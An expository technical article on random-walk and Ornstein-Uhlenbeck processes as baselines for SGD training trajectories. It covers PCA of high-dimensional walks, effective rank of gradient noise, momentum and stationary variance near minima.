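# Random walk and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck models as baselines for neural network training, and where they break down

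## Stochastic gradient descent as a random process

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A network computes its output using many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which form a vector θ. A loss function L(θ) measures how badly the network does on a set of training examples, and training lowers the loss by changing θ in many small steps. Each step uses a random sample of the examples, so it is slightly wrong, and the sum of these errors makes up part of the path that θ takes.

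Sums of random errors are well understood, so researchers compare training runs with two simple processes of this kind. In a free random walk, independent steps accumulate and nothing pulls the walker back. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck (OU) process, which George Uhlenbeck and Leonard Ornstein described in 1930, adds a pull towards a centre, proportional to the walker's distance from it.

### The update and its noise

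The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and a small step against it lowers the loss. Computing it exactly takes a pass through all N training examples. SGD instead picks a batch of B examples and averages the gradients of those alone. With gₖ(θ) for the batch gradient at step k, the update is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η gₖ(θₖ)

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The gradient noise δgₖ(θ) is the batch gradient minus the full gradient. Putting it into the update gives

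θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ) − η δgₖ(θₖ)

The middle term is the step that full-gradient descent would take from the same point, and the last term is the error. This split is exact. If every example has the same chance of entering the batch, the error averages to zero at any fixed θ.

The noise covariance C(θ) describes the size and shape of the noise. It is a matrix with the variance of each noise component on the diagonal and the covariances between components elsewhere. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026) show in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that, for batches of fresh, independent examples, C(θ) equals the covariance of single-example gradients divided by the batch size B. A modeller therefore can't tune it as a free constant. Sampling without replacement from a finite dataset of N examples multiplies this covariance by 1 − B/N,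 which falls to zero when the batch is the whole dataset.

In practice training runs in epochs. During one epoch the algorithm uses every example once, in M = N/B batches. Most training also adds momentum, which carries over a share β of the previous step. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write the update with momentum as

vₖ = β vₖ₋₁ − η gₖ(θₖ₋₁),  θₖ = θₖ₋₁ + vₖ

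With momentum, each batch gradient keeps moving the parameters after its own step. Its push is multiplied by β at each later step, and the total movement adds up to 1/(1 − β) times the original push. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, with β = 0.9842, which makes the total about 63 times the original push.

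The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues h are the curvatures of the loss surface along the corresponding eigenvectors. A direction with small h is flat, meaning the slope barely changes along it.

### A two-parameter example

Suppose the parameters are θ = (x, y) and there are four training examples, at (1, 10), (1, −10), (−1, 10) and (−1, −10). The loss on the example at (a, b) is ½(x − a)² + ½ · 0.01 · (y − b)². The average loss over the four examples is ½x² + ½ · 0.01 · y² plus a constant, which is a valley with steep sides along x and a gently sloping floor along y. Its minimum is at the origin. The full gradient is (x, 0.01y), and the Hessian is diagonal, with curvature 1 along x and 0.01 along y.

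With batches of a single example, M = 4. At the starting point (2, 20), the full gradient is (2, 0.2). Drawing the example (1, 10) gives a batch gradient of (1, 0.1), so the step is half as long as the full-gradient step. Drawing (−1, −10) gives (3, 0.3), and the step is 1.5 times as long. Over the four examples, the noise is ±1 in x and ±0.1 in y, with variances 1 and 0.01 and no covariance, so C equals H. The examples were chosen to make the two equal, but a rough proportionality between them is a common assumption for real networks near a minimum.

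With η = 0.1, the gradient term multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.999 at every step. After fifty steps, about 0.5 percent of the initial x remains, compared with 95 percent of the initial y. Over those fifty steps alone, x would appear to fluctuate around zero and y to wander almost freely, although the same algorithm on the same loss produced both.

### What a baseline is for

A baseline is a simple process with known behaviour that shows what a training record would look like if nothing more were going on. Training records need one because summed noise is smooth. The steps of a random walk are unrelated to each other, but their running total changes little from one step to the next, drifts away from its starting point and can stay on one side of it for a long time. Its squared distance from the start grows, on average, in proportion to the number of steps. Continued movement of a network's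 parameters away from their initial values is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network is still learning.

The same caution applies to low-dimensional paths. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, on arithmetic modulo 97 to study grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and much later suddenly starts to generalize. Xu saved the attention weights every 100 steps and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which data vary most. A single direction accounted for 68–83% of the variance.

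A long free random walk in very many dimensions puts about 60% of its variance into one direction, which can look like motion along a line, so only the excess over that figure is informative. Xu measured this excess and found that grokking runs were 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random-walk baseline. This is good evidence against a free random walk but much weaker evidence for anything specific to grokking, because a random walk with a steady drift would also exceed that baseline, and control runs that never grokked also gave moderately high values.

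*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) optimized a single input vector, rather than the network's weights, so that a frozen language model would reproduce a given text, and lengthened the text one token at a time. In spaces of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions, 30–100 principal components accounted for 99% of the variance in the vector's path. The corresponding number for Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's free random walk is about 66, so the component count alone is poor evidence of hidden structure in the path.

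Shapes in a plot can also mislead. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) tracks the outputs of small transformers over 150,000 training steps and reports turning points in the plane of the first two principal components. Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of the random walk, also produces turning points in this plane. The paper treats its turning points as meaningful only because they agree with a separate measurement, the loss on tasks from outside the training distribution. Neuroscientists have encountered the same problem in recordings of brain activity. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Shinn's demonstration that PCA finds oscillations in data that are smooth in time or space but do not oscillate.

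Simple processes have practical advantages over elaborate ones as baselines. Researchers can solve them exactly, which gives formulas for the expected distance, the spread of positions and the division of variance among principal components. They also have few constants, which makes them harder to adjust to fit any given training record.

The constants in these models can be estimated from the recorded steps of a training run. The average step estimates the drift, the scatter of the steps estimates the noise, and the dependence of the steps on position estimates the pull. Curvature and noise can also be measured directly. Kühn and Rosenow, for example, tracked the gradient noise of one network along 5,000 Hessian eigenvectors for 20,000 steps. Once the constants are fixed, a mismatch between the model's predictions and the recorded run points to a wrong assumption in the model.

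### A ladder of models

Five models range from the crudest description of training to the algorithm itself. In the first three, ξₖ is a random step with zero mean. To match SGD without momentum, we set ξₖ = −η δgₖ, so its covariance is η²C.

The free random walk drops the gradient altogether:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + ξₖ

The random walk's expected squared displacement after n steps is n times the sum of the variances in η²C. Squared displacement therefore grows as nᶜ with diffusion exponent c = 1. With momentum, the corresponding model is a walk in which each random push persists but shrinks by the factor β at each step.

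A random walk with constant drift adds the same small displacement μ at every step:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + μ + ξₖ

This model adds a constant drift μ to each random step. After n steps, the drift contributes n²|μ|² to the expected squared displacement, while the noise contributes an amount proportional to n, so the drift eventually dominates. A drift one hundredth the size of a typical random step is too small to notice in any single step, but its contribution equals that of the noise after 10,000 steps.

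The OU process replaces the constant drift with a pull towards a minimum θ*:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηH(θₖ − θ*) + ξₖ

Statisticians know this discrete form as an AR(1) process. The pull is the exact gradient term for a quadratic loss, so the model now contains the shape of the loss surface. It also contains a memory. Along a direction of curvature h, the process forgets its position over a relaxation time τ of about 1/(ηh) steps, which is 10 steps for x and 1,000 for y in the two-parameter example. Pull and noise eventually balance, and the positions settle into a stationary distribution whose width depends on the learning rate, the noise and the curvature. In continuous time, with t advancing by η at each step and W standing for Brownian motion, the OU process reads

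dθ = −H(θ − θ*) dt + √η C^(1/2) dW

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived an OU equation of this kind for SGD with a constant learning rate. Two works from 2026 state precisely the sense in which it holds. As the learning rate η shrinks with the batch size B fixed, the path of θ approaches deterministic, continuous-time gradient descent. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman obtain the OU process by scaling up the deviations from this path by √(B/η). *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD* (2026) contains a similar theorem for the late part of a run. After an initial period is discarded, the distance from the minimum divided by √η converges to a stationary OU process as η goes to zero.

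The fourth model is a stochastic differential equation (SDE), a continuous-time equation with a deterministic part and a random part:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √η C(θ)^(1/2) dW

Treating SGD as a random process allows for a loss of any shape and noise that changes with position. The noise can change with position when the training examples' losses differ in curvature as well as in the location of their minima. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) models this case with one parameter. The variance of the noise at position θ is d + Γθ², where d comes from differences in slope at the minimum of the average loss and Γ from differences in curvature. The noise therefore grows as the parameter moves away from that minimum, which no OU process can reproduce because its noise is constant.

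Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, explain the factor √η in the SDE by matching variances. One SGD step corresponds to a time η, over which Brownian motion has variance η. The factor √η multiplies this variance by another η, and including C(θ) gives η²C(θ), the variance of the noise in one SGD step. Since C(θ) falls as the batch size B grows, the strength of the noise term scales as η/B, which Huang and Deng (2026), in their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, treat as an effective temperature. Li and colleagues prove that the SDE approximates the distribution of SGD runs. When η is small, averages over many runs are close to those of the SDE, but any single run may follow a quite different path.

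At the top of the ladder stands the exact discrete update,

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇Lₖ(θₖ)

where Lₖ is the loss on batch k. Ignashin and colleagues describe it as deterministic motion on a surface that changes with every batch, in contrast to a particle that random forces push around on a fixed surface. What it restores is the finite length of the steps. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the simplest case, one parameter on a quadratic loss without noise. The parameter after k steps is (1 − ηh)ᵏ times its starting value. It shrinks smoothly while ηh is below 1, jumps back and forth across the minimum when ηh is between 1 and 2, and diverges above 2. The continuous equation gives smooth decay at every learning rate.

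The AR(1) form of the OU process has the same threshold at 2 because its steps are finite, but the SDE does not. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, start from the discrete update and recover the threshold in continuous-time equations for the mean and covariance of θ. These equations are approximate because they require the distribution of θ to stay close to Gaussian.

### The assumptions behind the two baselines

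The free random walk and the OU process, as models of SGD, rest on these assumptions:

- The noise covariance is the same at every position that the trajectory visits, so C(θ) = C.
- The noise at one step is independent of the noise at all other steps.
- The noise is Gaussian, on the grounds that a batch gradient averages many separate contributions.
- The loss is quadratic around a minimum for the OU process, and flat for the free random walk.
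- The record is long enough for averages over a single run to match the long-run predictions of the model.
- The steps are small, with ηh far below 1 in every direction, so that a continuous-time equation can replace the discrete update.

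## The free random walk and how it looks under principal component analysis

In a free random walk, each step consists only of gradient noise. The steps scatter over every direction with any noise, yet a PCA plot of a long walk shows a smooth arc. The arc follows from the distances between positions and the angles between steps.

### Distances and angles

Let ξ₁, …, ξₙ be independent, zero-mean steps in d dimensions, with covariance matrix Σ (η²C for SGD without momentum). In this section, t indexes steps and k indexes principal components. After n steps, the squared distance from the start is the sum of the squared step lengths |ξₜ|², plus twice the sum of the inner products ξₛ·ξₜ over all pairs of steps. The inner products average to zero, and each squared length averages to the trace tr Σ, the sum of the variances in all directions. The expected squared distance is therefore n tr Σ, which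 grows linearly with n. In units where tr Σ = 1, a typical step has length 1 and the distance from the start after n steps is about √n.

In one dimension this holds only as an average over many walks, but in high dimensions it holds for almost every individual walk, because the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another. The inner product of two steps is a sum of d terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. Its standard deviation is √tr(Σ²), or 1/√d if the noise is equally strong in all directions. In 10,000 dimensions, the typical cosine between two steps is therefore 0.01, so the angle is within about half a degree of 90. A walk of 1,000 steps has roughly half a million pairs of steps, and even the least perpendicular pair would be at about 87 degrees.

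By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two positions is then close to the number of steps between them. Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, give the full distribution of this squared distance for Gaussian steps. Its relative spread in d dimensions is √(2/d), or 1.4% when d is 10,000, so the walk almost never returns near a place it has visited. They studied influenza H3N2, whose evolution earlier researchers had mapped in two to five dimensions. They found that the squared distance between strains grew linearly with the years separating them, and that a random walk in fewer than ten dimensions was unlikely to have produced the data.

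### From steps to principal components

Moore and Ahmed also worked out what PCA does to such a walk, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then took up the derivation for neural networks. Stack the n positions as the rows of a matrix X and the n steps as the rows of a matrix R. Each position minus the one before it is a step, so

SX = R

where S has 1 along the diagonal and −1 just below it. Its inverse S⁻¹ has 1 everywhere on and below the diagonal, and X = S⁻¹R expresses the positions as running sums of the steps.

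PCA first subtracts the average position. Multiplying X by the centring matrix P = I − 11ᵀ/n does this, where 1 stands for a column of ones. The variances along the principal components are, up to a constant factor, the eigenvalues of (PX)ᵀ(PX). That matrix has d rows and d columns, which for ResNet-50 means about 25 million of each. Swapping the order of the factors gives a matrix with only n rows and columns and the same non-zero eigenvalues:

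(PX)(PX)ᵀ = P S⁻¹ RRᵀ S⁻ᵀ P

Only RRᵀ is random. Its entries are the inner products of the steps, with diagonal entries close to 1 and the others around 1/√d in size. There are about n² of these small entries, and together they spread the eigenvalues of RRᵀ over a range from about (1 − √(n/d))² to (1 + √(n/d))². When d is much larger than n, this range narrows around 1 and RRᵀ approaches the identity matrix. Replacing RRᵀ with the identity leaves P S⁻¹S⁻ᵀ P, which is not random.

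To find its eigenvectors, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that S is almost a circulant matrix, one in which each row repeats the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Only one corner entry is different, and its effect fades as the walk gets longer. The eigenvectors of every circulant matrix are Fourier modes, that is, sine and cosine waves. Moore and Ahmed reach the eigenvalues without the approximation. The inverse of P S⁻¹S⁻ᵀ P, restricted to vectors with zero mean, has 1, 2, 2, …, 2, 1 on the diagonal and −1 on either side of it. Its eigenvectors are cosines that complete k half-waves over the length of the walk, and the variances are

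λₖ = 1 / (2 − 2 cos(πk/n)) ≈ n²/(π²k²)

The approximation uses cos x ≈ 1 − x²/2 and is good while k is much smaller than n.

The total variance is the sum of squared distances from the average position, which Moore and Ahmed calculate as (n² − 1)/6, or n²/6 for a long walk. Dividing λₖ by this total gives the share of the k-th component:

share of component k = 6/(π²k²)

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein give a different total, n(n + 1)/2, which is the sum of squared distances from the starting point. Shares calculated with this total would add up to only a third, but they then rescale the shares to add up to one, which leads to the same formula.

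The first component therefore explains 61% of the variance, the first two explain 76% and the first twelve explain 95%. Both papers give about 80% for the first two, which is slightly too high. Under the formula, explaining 99% takes 61 components, slightly fewer than the 66 that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein report.

Neither n nor d appears in these shares. Saving only every hundredth position gives the same result, since the sum of a hundred independent steps is itself an independent step. Even very short records come close. The exact formula gives the first component a share of 62% with ten saved positions and 68% with four.

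The distribution of the steps matters little too, as long as its variance is finite. In *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested the distribution of gradient noise in LeNet, a small image classifier, by freezing its parameters and drawing thousands of batches of 100 examples. The noise passed a test for a Gaussian distribution in 57–67% of the parameters, and a test for a power law, which can have infinite variance, in practically none.

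### Why the projections are cosines

PCA finds the direction along which the positions are most spread out. Since the steps are perpendicular and of equal length, any direction within the space of the walk is a weighted sum of the steps, and the walker's coordinate along it changes at step t by the weight of that step. A step in the middle of the walk separates the first half of the positions from the second half, while the first or last step separates only one position from the rest. The spread is therefore widest when the weights are large in the middle and close to zero at the ends. The best weights form half a sine wave, and their running sum, which gives the walker's coordinate, is half a cosine wave.

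Later components have to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, so their weights change sign more often and the coordinate swings back and forth over a smaller range. At step t the coordinate along component k is

√(2n)/(πk) · cos(πkt/n)

up to an arbitrary overall sign. In continuous time these cosines are the principal modes of Brownian motion, a classical result that *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* traces to Karhunen–Loève theory, the version of PCA for random functions.

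Plotting one cosine against another gives a Lissajous curve. The second component plotted against the first is a parabola, because cos 2x = 2 cos² x − 1. The third component is a cubic function of the first, which gives an S-shaped curve. The plot of the third component against the second crosses itself once, at a point the walk reaches one sixth and five sixths of the way through, although its positions in the full space at those two times are far apart.

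### A walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of this size with Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions. With a typical step length of 1, each coordinate of a step has variance 1/10,000, and the walk ends about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from its starting point. The squared distances of its points from their average position add up to 1,000²/6 ≈ 166,667. The formulas divide this total as follows.

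| Component | Variance λₖ | Share | Running total | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101,321 | 60.8% | 60.8% | 14.2 |
| 2 | 25,330 | 15.2% | 76.0% | 7.1 |
| 3 | 11,258 | 6.8% | 82.7% | 4.7 |
| 4 | 6,333 | 3.8% | 86.5% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 4,053 | 2.4% | 89.0% | 2.8 |
| 12 | 704 | 0.4% | 95.1% | 1.2 |

Along the first component, the walker moves from 14.2 to −14.2, a distance of 28.5, compared with 31.6 between its endpoints in the full space. This looks like steady travel in one direction because PCA chose the direction from a 10,000-dimensional space, after the fact, to fit this particular walk. In the plane of components 2 and 3, the path appears to cross itself at steps 167 and 833, but the walker's positions at those steps are about 26 step lengths apart.

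For the first five components, the simulated coordinates differed from the predicted cosines by less than the width of the plotted lines. The variance shares also matched, except for the last components, which have almost no variance. The approximation n²/(π²k²) is too small for these, giving 0.10 for the last component where the exact formula gives ¼.

This agreement is closer than one would expect from the argument based on RRᵀ. With n/d = 0.1, the eigenvalues of RRᵀ range from about 0.47 to 1.73, whereas those of an identity matrix all equal 1. This spread has little effect on the leading components because each is a weighted sum over hundreds of steps, and the squared length of such a sum has a relative error of only about √(2/d), however many steps the walk has.

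Real training steps also vary in length, so Tarasov and colleagues built their baseline walks by shuffling the lengths of the recorded jumps and pointing each jump in a random direction. For the smaller language models, the recorded paths needed 82–89% as many components as these artificial walks to reach 99% of the variance. Most of the apparent simplicity of those paths was therefore a property of running sums in general. However, shuffling removes any trend in the lengths, so a run with a shrinking learning rate needs a baseline walk whose steps shrink in the same order.

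### Momentum

With momentum, the equation for the walk becomes SX = QR, where Q has 1 on the diagonal, β just below it, β² below that, and so on. Q is also nearly circulant for a long walk, so the eigenvectors remain Fourier modes. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula for the eigenvalues factors into the free-walk value and a correction:

λₖ = 1 / (2 − 2 cos(πk/n)) × 1 / (1 + β² − 2β cos(πk/n))

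For small k, the correction is very nearly 1/(1 − β)² for every component, so it cancels out of the shares of variance. It starts to fall once k exceeds about n(1 − β)/π, because momentum smooths the path over roughly 1/(1 − β) steps, which reduces the variance of the later, fast-oscillating components and barely affects the slow ones. As n grows with β fixed, this threshold moves out to components that explain very little of the variance, and the share of component k again tends to 6/(π²k²).

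In a finite walk, momentum increases the share of variance in the first components. With β = 0.9 and 1,000 steps, the first component's share rises from 61% to about 62.5%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded their ResNet-50 run, which used β = 0.9842, in stretches of 1,500 steps. A free walk with that momentum and length would have about 68% of its variance in the first component and 84% in the first two, so the first-component baseline for these stretches is several percentage points above the usual 61%. Their 1,000-step simulations fitted the formula closely, except in the leading components at β = 0.999, where the memory of the momentum is as long as the walk.

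### Effective rank: the condition that fails first

The derivation allows noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein require only that the rank of the covariance matrix be much larger than the number of steps. But rank counts every direction with any variance at all, however little, and a few strong directions can dominate a matrix of very high rank. The effective rank takes the sizes into account:

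r = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

If m directions share the variance equally and the others have none, the effective rank r equals m. The learning rate cancels, so Σ and the gradient-noise covariance C have the same effective rank. The typical cosine between two steps is 1/√r, so r replaces d. RRᵀ approaches the identity only when r is well above n.

Jung and Marron (2009), in *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context*, prove the corresponding limit for a fixed number of samples. As the dimension grows, the matrix of inner products between samples approaches a multiple of the identity if tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)² goes to zero, that is, if r grows without bound. The theorem also requires bounded fourth moments and limits on the dependence between coordinates. They apply it to covariance matrices whose i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i⁻ˢ, where the condition holds for s up to 1. It fails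 for larger s because the first few eigenvalues keep a fixed fraction of the total however many dimensions are added.

Measured gradient noise falls on both sides of that line. Xie and colleagues found power-law spectra with exponents s between 1.26 and 1.43 for LeNet, and about 0.86 for a two-layer fully connected network. For LeNet, which has 62,006 parameters, these exponents imply an effective rank of about 7 to 14. An exponent of 0.86 would give an effective rank of roughly 400 in a network with 100,000 parameters. These estimates come from fitted curves, and the largest eigenvalues, which affect the effective rank most, deviated somewhat from the fit. Still, LeNet's effective rank would have to be about a hundred times larger to match the number of steps in even a 1,000-step run.

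Other papers also report or assume that the noise is concentrated in relatively few directions. *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017) reports that the noise covariance of several image classifiers had a rank of 0.3–2% of its full size. This rank counts every direction with non-negligible variance, so the effective rank must be lower. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) assumes a few equal, dominant eigenvalues and neglects the rest, so r is the number of dominant eigenvalues.

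*Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) gives one reason for the concentration. In a network with a linear output layer, the error signal reaches the features (the activations that feed this layer) only through the output weights. The noise in the features' updates therefore has a rank no higher than the number of outputs, which is ten for a ten-class classifier. The theorem does not cover the noise in the network's parameters as a whole, which can have a higher rank.

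A language model provides a more direct test of whether RRᵀ resembles the identity. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) analyses a 51-million-parameter transformer, saved every 200 steps, and compares small groups of successive updates. If the noise were equally strong in all directions, the eigenvalues within a group would be almost identical, with a standard deviation of about 0.1% of their mean. The standard deviation was 69% of the mean in one run, and it was hundreds of times the prediction in every group of every run. Part of the discrepancy comes from the optimizer, AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step separately. Updates that span 200 steps also contain drift, so the result doesn't isolate the noise of plain SGD.

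The results for the leading components hold at a lower effective rank than the rest of the derivation requires. *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024) studies the same problem in economic time series. It defines effective rank as the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is never larger than r and grows without bound exactly when r does. For pure random walks, the share of variance explained by the kth leading component approaches 6/(π²k²) whenever this effective rank grows without bound, even if the number of steps grows much faster.

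Their simulations, which include a weak pull towards the mean, show how quickly the results approach the limit as the number of series grows. With 20 independent series of equal variance, the typical error in the first share was 22–24% of its value; with 100 series it was 11–12%, and with 1,000 about 4%. Lengthening the series from 20 to 1,000 time points barely changed these errors. Consistent with this, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein ran 1,000 steps with a randomly generated covariance matrix in 1,000 dimensions, which has an effective rank of about 500, and found that the leading shares still matched the formula closely.

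At the effective rank of LeNet's noise (r = 11), however, the same error estimate gives a scatter of about ten percentage points around 61% from one free walk to the next. If the noise in Xu's grokking transformers was as concentrated as LeNet's, most of the gap of 5 to 20 standard deviations between them and the random-walk baseline would disappear. A convincing baseline therefore needs the measured noise covariance, or at least its effective rank.

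*When and Why Muon Wins* (2026) describes a way to measure the noise directly. The method freezes the network at a checkpoint, switches off dropout (the random disabling of units during training), computes the gradients of many independent batches, and forms a sample covariance for each weight matrix. The paper's effective rank uses the square root of the covariance matrix, which evens out the eigenvalues and gives a higher number than r, so the two measures can't be used interchangeably.

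A recorded trajectory also contains information about r. In *Spurious Factor Analysis*, Onatski and Wang (2021) advise researchers always to compare PCA of the positions with PCA of the steps between them. In a free walk with high effective rank, the first component still accounts for 61% of the variance in the positions, but the variance in the steps is spread almost evenly across components. Moore and Ahmed instead find the principal components of the first half of a walk and measure the variance of the second half along them. In a 100-dimensional walk with equal noise in every direction, the first component largely lost its dominance. They then made 14 of the 100 directions a hundred times as variable as the others, which lowers the effective rank to about 16. When they cut the second half into stretches of 25 positions and averaged the results, all 14 directions were visible.

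## The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process as a model of training near a minimum

Unlike a free random walk, an OU process has a finite stationary variance and a finite correlation time. Formulas for both follow from the SGD update under a few assumptions.

### From SGD to the OU process

Mandt and colleagues reach the OU process from SGD with a constant learning rate by making four assumptions. The first, which rests on the central limit theorem, is that the gradient noise is Gaussian with covariance C(θ). The second assumption is that this covariance barely changes over the region that the parameters visit, so that a constant C can replace C(θ). The update is then

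θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) − η C^(1/2) zₖ

where zₖ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The third assumption is that the steps are small enough for a continuous-time equation to replace this update. The fourth is that the loss is quadratic wherever the parameters settle, with positive curvature in every direction, so that the gradient is H(θ − θ*). With time counted in steps, the result is

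dθ = −ηH(θ − θ*) dt + η C^(1/2) dW

*A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2016) makes the same assumptions but advances time by η at each step, which gives the form of the OU equation introduced earlier, with √η in front of the noise. Both versions have the same stationary distribution and assume that the noise is independent from step to step.

Of the four assumptions, the formulas below for the mean, the variance and the displacement need only a quadratic loss and independent noise of constant covariance. Gaussian noise matters only for the shape of the stationary distribution, and continuous time only simplifies the algebra. In the two-parameter valley described earlier, for example, the noise is far from Gaussian because it takes only two values in each direction, but the formulas still give the right variances as long as every batch is a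 fresh random draw.

Mandt and colleagues note that the assumptions often fail while the algorithm is still searching for a minimum. Once the loss looks quadratic, the gradient at first outweighs the noise, and the parameters move fairly directly toward the minimum. They start to sample from the stationary distribution only later. They can then stay near a deep minimum for a very long time, because the typical escape time grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier.

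### Relaxation, spread and displacement in one direction

Let x be the distance from the minimum along a direction of curvature h, and let c be the variance of the gradient noise δ in that direction. (In this section, c does not stand for the diffusion exponent.) The update is

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηh) xₖ − η δₖ

Applying it repeatedly gives

xₖ = (1 − ηh)ᵏ x₀ − η [δₖ₋₁ + (1 − ηh) δₖ₋₂ + (1 − ηh)² δₖ₋₃ + …]

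The starting position and every past noise term shrink by the factor 1 − ηh at each step. For small ηh, this factor to the power k is close to e^(−ηhk), which falls to 37% after

τ = 1/(ηh)

steps. This is the relaxation time.

The variance follows from a balance. The new noise is independent of the current position, so at each step the old variance shrinks by (1 − ηh)² and the noise adds η²c. In the stationary distribution these two effects cancel:

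σ² = (1 − ηh)² σ² + η²c

σ² = ηc / (h(2 − ηh)) ≈ ηc/(2h)

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) proves the exact expression for every ηh between 0 and 2. The approximation on the right comes from the continuous-time model. Doubling the learning rate doubles the variance, and doubling the batch size halves it, because c is inversely proportional to B. Momentum multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − β).

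Two positions D steps apart share a covariance of σ²e^(−D/τ), since the later position still contains that fraction of the earlier one and everything else in it is new noise. The expected squared displacement is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance:

E(xₖ₊D − xₖ)² = 2σ²(1 − e^(−D/τ))

When D is much smaller than τ, the right-hand side is approximately 2σ²D/τ. The curvature cancels in this expression, which equals η²cD, the displacement of a free random walk. An OU process therefore looks like a free walk in any record much shorter than its relaxation time τ. When D is much larger than τ, the displacement levels off at 2σ².

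In the two-parameter valley with η = 0.1, the variance is about 0.05 along both x and y, but the relaxation time is 10 steps along x and 1,000 along y. Over 10 steps, the typical displacement is 0.25 along x and 0.03 along y. Over 10,000 steps, it is 0.32 along both.

The formula for σ² fails as h approaches zero because the predicted spread grows without bound. At a minimum with no curvature, the loss grows as a power m > 2 of the distance, and the balance between pull and noise gives a spread proportional to η^(1/m) instead of η^(1/2). *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) analyses SGD on this scale. If m = 4, for example, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 16 only halves the spread, whereas at a quadratic minimum it would cut the spread to a quarter.

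### The covariance matrix and equal spread

The same balance in all directions at once gives an equation for the stationary covariance matrix Σ. At leading order in η it is

HΣ + ΣH = ηC

Mathematicians call this a Lyapunov equation. In coordinates along the Hessian's eigenvectors, its solution is

Σᵢⱼ = ηCᵢⱼ/(hᵢ + hⱼ)

The diagonal entries are the one-dimensional variances ηc/(2h). If the noise in two directions is correlated, the positions are correlated as well.

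Taking the trace of the equation shows that the average loss above the minimum, ½ tr(HΣ), equals (η/4) tr C. This prediction doesn't involve the curvature, so a researcher can check it using only the learning rate, the total gradient noise and the excess loss.

The same equation gives the stationary covariance in the OU limit theorems of *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD* and of Zantedeschi and Muthuraman. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman also show that the linearized discrete update has this covariance at leading order in η, but they do not claim that SGD on a nonlinear loss has a stationary distribution.

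Now suppose that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, C = κH. The solution is

Σ = (ηκ/2) I

where I is the identity matrix, so the parameters spread equally far in all directions. A steep direction has a stronger pull than a flat one, but its noise variance is larger by the same factor. Mandt and colleagues give conditions for this case. The loss must be a negative log-probability, the dataset must be large, and the model being trained must be the one that generated the data. The covariance of single-example gradients then equals H, and the variance is η/(2B) in every direction.

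If the noise were instead equally strong in all directions, the variance would be proportional to 1/h, and the weights would spread ten times as far along a direction with a hundredth of the curvature. Measuring how variance depends on curvature therefore also tests the shape of the noise, provided the record is long enough for the variance in the flat directions to settle.

### Constant-rate SGD as a Bayesian sampler

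In Bayesian statistics, the posterior distribution describes how plausible each set of parameters is, given the data and prior beliefs. If L(θ) is the negative log of the joint probability of parameters and data, divided by the number of examples N, the posterior density is proportional to exp(−N L(θ)). Near a minimum this is a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹/N. The stationary distribution of SGD is a Gaussian with the same centre, so Mandt and colleagues propose running SGD at a constant learning rate and treating the recorded parameter values as approximate samples from the posterior.

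The centres of the two distributions agree automatically, but their spreads do not. Mandt and colleagues choose the learning rate that minimizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions. For a model with d parameters, this rate is

η = 2d/(N tr C)

Rescaling by a single number can correct the size of the distribution but not its shape. When C is proportional to H, SGD spreads equally in all directions, whereas the posterior extends furthest along the flattest directions. Plain SGD therefore samples from a distribution of the wrong shape unless all the curvatures are equal, even when the model is correct and the dataset is large.

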